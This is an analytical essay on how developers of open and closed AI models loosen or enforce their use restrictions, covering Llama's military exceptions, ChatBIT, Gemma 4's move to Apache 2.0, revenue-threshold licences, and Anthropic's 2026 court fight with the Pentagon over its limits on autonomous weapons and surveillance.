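Tracing Gemma into somebody else's product is useful only if Google still wants people to follow Gemma's terms. Since April 2026, Google has released new Gemma models without those terms. Meta's written terms still forbid military use of Llama, but the company has opened the models to the armed forces of the United States and many of its allies. Both companies wrote their own licences and were entitled to do this, so a use restriction lasts only as long as the developer wants to keep it.

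### ChatBIT

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using the model for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and for anything covered by American arms-export rules. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described building a military tool, ChatBIT, on Llama 2. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters story of 1 November, reports that the researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. They fine-tuned the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights to process intelligence and support operational decisions, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

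ChatBIT's military value is unclear. The researchers reported that it did better than some models about 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but they did not say how they measured this or whether the army used it. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, pointed out that they had added only 100,000 military dialogue records, "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens most models learn from. Her comparison understates what Llama contributed. Meta had already done the expensive general training, so the researchers only had to add the military data.

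ChatBIT clearly breached the policy. Its researchers named Llama in a paper they signed, so they evidently did not fear the consequences. Two researchers at a Chinese aviation company with army ties also wrote that they had used Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare in the air. Reuters could report these cases because the researchers had published them, and a military unit that kept quiet would have been much harder to find.

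Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A spokesperson added that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. That argument is a weak defence of the ban because it implies that obeying it mattered little, though it may be right about the balance of power. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that anybody could keep China away from such models.

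### Meta's exception for allies

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that American agencies and contractors working on national security could use Llama for military purposes. Deccan Herald lists Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen, Palantir and Anduril among the companies involved. Meta also made the offer to the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

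Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if people around the world adopted American open models. He mentioned tracking terrorists and improving cybersecurity as possible uses. Meta also had a reason to please Washington because, according to Deccan Herald, its executives feared harsh regulation of open models, and the ChatBIT story had increased that fear. The story may have influenced the timing of the announcement more than the decision, because TechRadar reports that Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its AI systems.

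In September 2025, Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union to the allies given access to Llama. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, he wrote that Meta would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government". He also wrote that open weights suit armed forces because they can run the model on their own secure systems and fine-tune it on secret data without sending anything to an AI company.

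Meta did not rewrite the ban when it announced all this. Its *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2, released shortly before the exception, forbids military use and mentions American laws on biological and chemical weapons. The Llama 4 policy, published five months after the exception, has the same clause. The Llama 3 policy on Meta's website still bans military use and does not mention allies.

A German army engineer who reads only the Llama 4 policy will conclude that the army may not use the model. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, however, Meta asks government agencies and their partners to email the company if they want to do something the policy prohibits, and says it will consider requests "on a case-by-case basis". A contractor that receives a waiver and passes an altered Llama model to a subcontractor has to include Meta's agreement, which still contains the ban. The subcontractor cannot tell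 from the agreement whether the waiver covers its own work. A French defence firm would presumably need a second waiver for the Llama models that read images, which Meta does not license to companies based in the EU.

BOOM's *Meta Grants US Government Access to Llama AI, Contradicting Policy* presents the exception as a contradiction and a moral dilemma for Llama's users. In Meta's defence, the company announced the change publicly and gave reasons, so this was not function creep as Koops defines it. Many rules also exempt governments, which, for example, may use weapons that private citizens may not.

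The exception turned a ban on using Llama in war into a ban on using it in war without Meta's approval. The Chinese army ignores the ban, and the American armed forces have permission. The ban still matters to a Brazilian or Indian defence contractor that cares about its legal position, but most people who wanted a ban on military use were probably not worried about that kind of user.

### Google drops Gemma's terms

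Google's older Gemma terms incorporated by reference a list of prohibited uses on a separate web page, which Google could edit without asking anyone. It is less clear whether a new prohibition would have bound people who already had the model. The terms state that they contain everything the parties had agreed "as of the date of acceptance", so a user could argue that only the original list applied. Google could reply that the user had agreed to whatever the page said.

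Google could also end the agreement if a user broke any term, and the user then had to delete every copy of Gemma and every model derived from it. A company that had spent a year fine-tuning Gemma could lose its work over a disputed breach. Google also reserved a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", the same words that BigScience used in its licence.

None of these powers applies to Gemma 4, which Google released under Apache 2.0 on 2 April 2026. Google said that developers need "autonomy, control, and clarity" and that the new licence spared them from having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service", which had been Google's own terms. By then people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants.

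These are good reasons for using a standard licence, but Google did not explain in the announcement why it no longer needed to forbid the uses on its old list. Perhaps the list had achieved little, since Google could not see what people did with their copies. Google still has such a list for Gemma 4 on its own servers, where it can see the requests.

### Other developers change their terms

DeepSeek dropped its use restrictions with R1, and its later V4-Pro model is also under the MIT licence. Meta followed in August 2026 by releasing Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) describes the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese competitors. It quotes Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, calling the licence "markedly different from Llama".

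Meta may still want some say over how people use Glimmer. The *Meta AI* page from Baseten, a company that hosts models, describes commercial use as "subject to its terms and usage policy". If Meta does have a separate policy, that policy conflicts with the licence in the way Chae and colleagues described for Alibaba's Qwen models.

NVIDIA and others have adopted OpenMDW, the Linux Foundation's permissive licence. OpenMDW (2026) counted 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers released under the licence by the end of August. The project had good reason to count its own users thoroughly, but the number is still small compared with the use of Apache 2.0 and MIT.

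Some developers have tightened their terms, mainly to make money. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* ("Open models no longer want everyone to use them for free", 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, compares five Chinese companies. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max now has a revenue threshold for large businesses, as does Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The thresholds are $20 million or $50 million a year, and some also cover AI assistants built on a model. Companies that use the models internally are exempt. Alibaba kept Apache 2.0 for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

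The threshold for K3 depends on a company's total revenue, not on what it earns from the model. A start-up that takes in $19 million a year entirely by selling access to K3 owes Moonshot nothing, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement as soon as it starts selling access. Moonshot has talked to Microsoft and the cloud company DigitalOcean about taking a share of up to 30%, but this has not yet produced much income.

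MiniMax, another of the five, prohibited all commercial use of its M2.7 model, then allowed it for M3 by users with revenue below $20 million. The M3 licence is looser but still stricter than MIT. DeepSeek left V4-Pro under MIT and sought more revenue by raising the price of its own hosted service by 350% at peak hours.

### Why use restrictions lose out

People who built products on Gemma 3 are still bound by the old terms, as Llama 4's users are by Meta's, but they can move to Gemma 4, which is newer and probably better. Restoring restrictions is much harder than dropping them. Apache 2.0 grants irrevocable rights, so Google cannot add a ban on harassment to the copies of Gemma 4 that people already have. It could put one in the licence for the next Gemma, but anyone who disliked the ban could stay with Gemma 4 or choose a competitor's model. A permissive release by a major developer therefore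 weakens the restrictions on later models, including those of other companies.

Competition adds to the pressure on developers to drop their restrictions. A hospital's lawyer has to check a model's list of prohibited uses, such as harassment, even if the hospital plans none of them. If an equally good model is available under Apache 2.0, which has no such list, the hospital may choose that one instead, and the developer of the restricted model would lose a user over terms meant to protect other people.

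Revenue thresholds survive this pressure better. Most users are below them or exempt, so they have no reason to switch models. The few companies above them advertise which models they host, so the developer can identify them and ask for payment. This fits Henderson and Lemley's expectation that companies will care more about their commercial terms than about their terms meant to prevent harm.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly circumstantial, since Google presented its change as a service to developers, not as a concession to rivals. Some developers have also resisted the trend. The makers of Apertus, a set of Swiss open models, added a use policy to an Apache licence. They are public research institutions, so they do not need to win customers in the way Google or Meta do.

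### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic has never published the weights of its Claude models, but it has fought harder over use restrictions than any other developer. Its dispute is with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the dispute began. From March 2025 the Pentagon used special versions of Claude, called Claude Gov, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic had already relaxed its usage policy for this work to allow analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence gathering. It still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting weapons kill without a human decision.

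These limits were "purely contractual". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model once it was running or shut it down. It therefore knew almost as little about how Claude was used as Meta knows about how Llama is used, even though Claude's weights had not been published. The difference was that the Pentagon had to come back to Anthropic for newer models.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

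On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept, or the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect military systems against sabotage. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The judge later observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to it.

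Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Who decides how the military uses a model

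Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, supported the government in court. One of its lawyers, Joel Thayer, argued that a company embedded in military systems cannot reserve "a private veto over lawful operations" and that people accountable to the public should set the terms of war. The Free Software Foundation objects to Meta's licence on similar grounds.

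Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that declines to sell something for one purpose is not vetoing that purpose. However, Thayer has a point about dependence, because a military that has built Claude into classified systems cannot replace it quickly, which gives the supplier some leverage in the meantime.

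### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The government had first claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. It later dropped this claim and warned instead that the company might supply a sabotaged update. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody fully understands. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

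On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation, made under a 2018 procurement law. It ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them, Neomi Rao, calling Claude "a fundamental black box", a description that would fit any rival's model equally well.

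Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress had indicated in its own words which threats it had in mind. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the September ruling stood.

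The cases were about how far a government may go in punishing a company that insists on use restrictions. Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise or whether a supplier could enforce them. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the measures Lin blocked could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Governments overrode promises about databases by changing or reinterpreting the law, whereas here the government tried to make it too expensive for Anthropic to keep its limits.

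Anthropic kept its two limits, though this does not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for the same purposes. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was already replacing Claude in its classified work.

Pentagon officials spent months trying to remove two clauses even though Anthropic could not check compliance with them. They evidently took the contract seriously, and they needed Anthropic's agreement to get its next model on the terms they wanted. If Anthropic had published Claude under Apache 2.0, they would have had nothing to negotiate. Under a licence like Llama's, they could have asked for the kind of waiver that Meta gave American contractors, and they would still have had the weights if Anthropic had refused.
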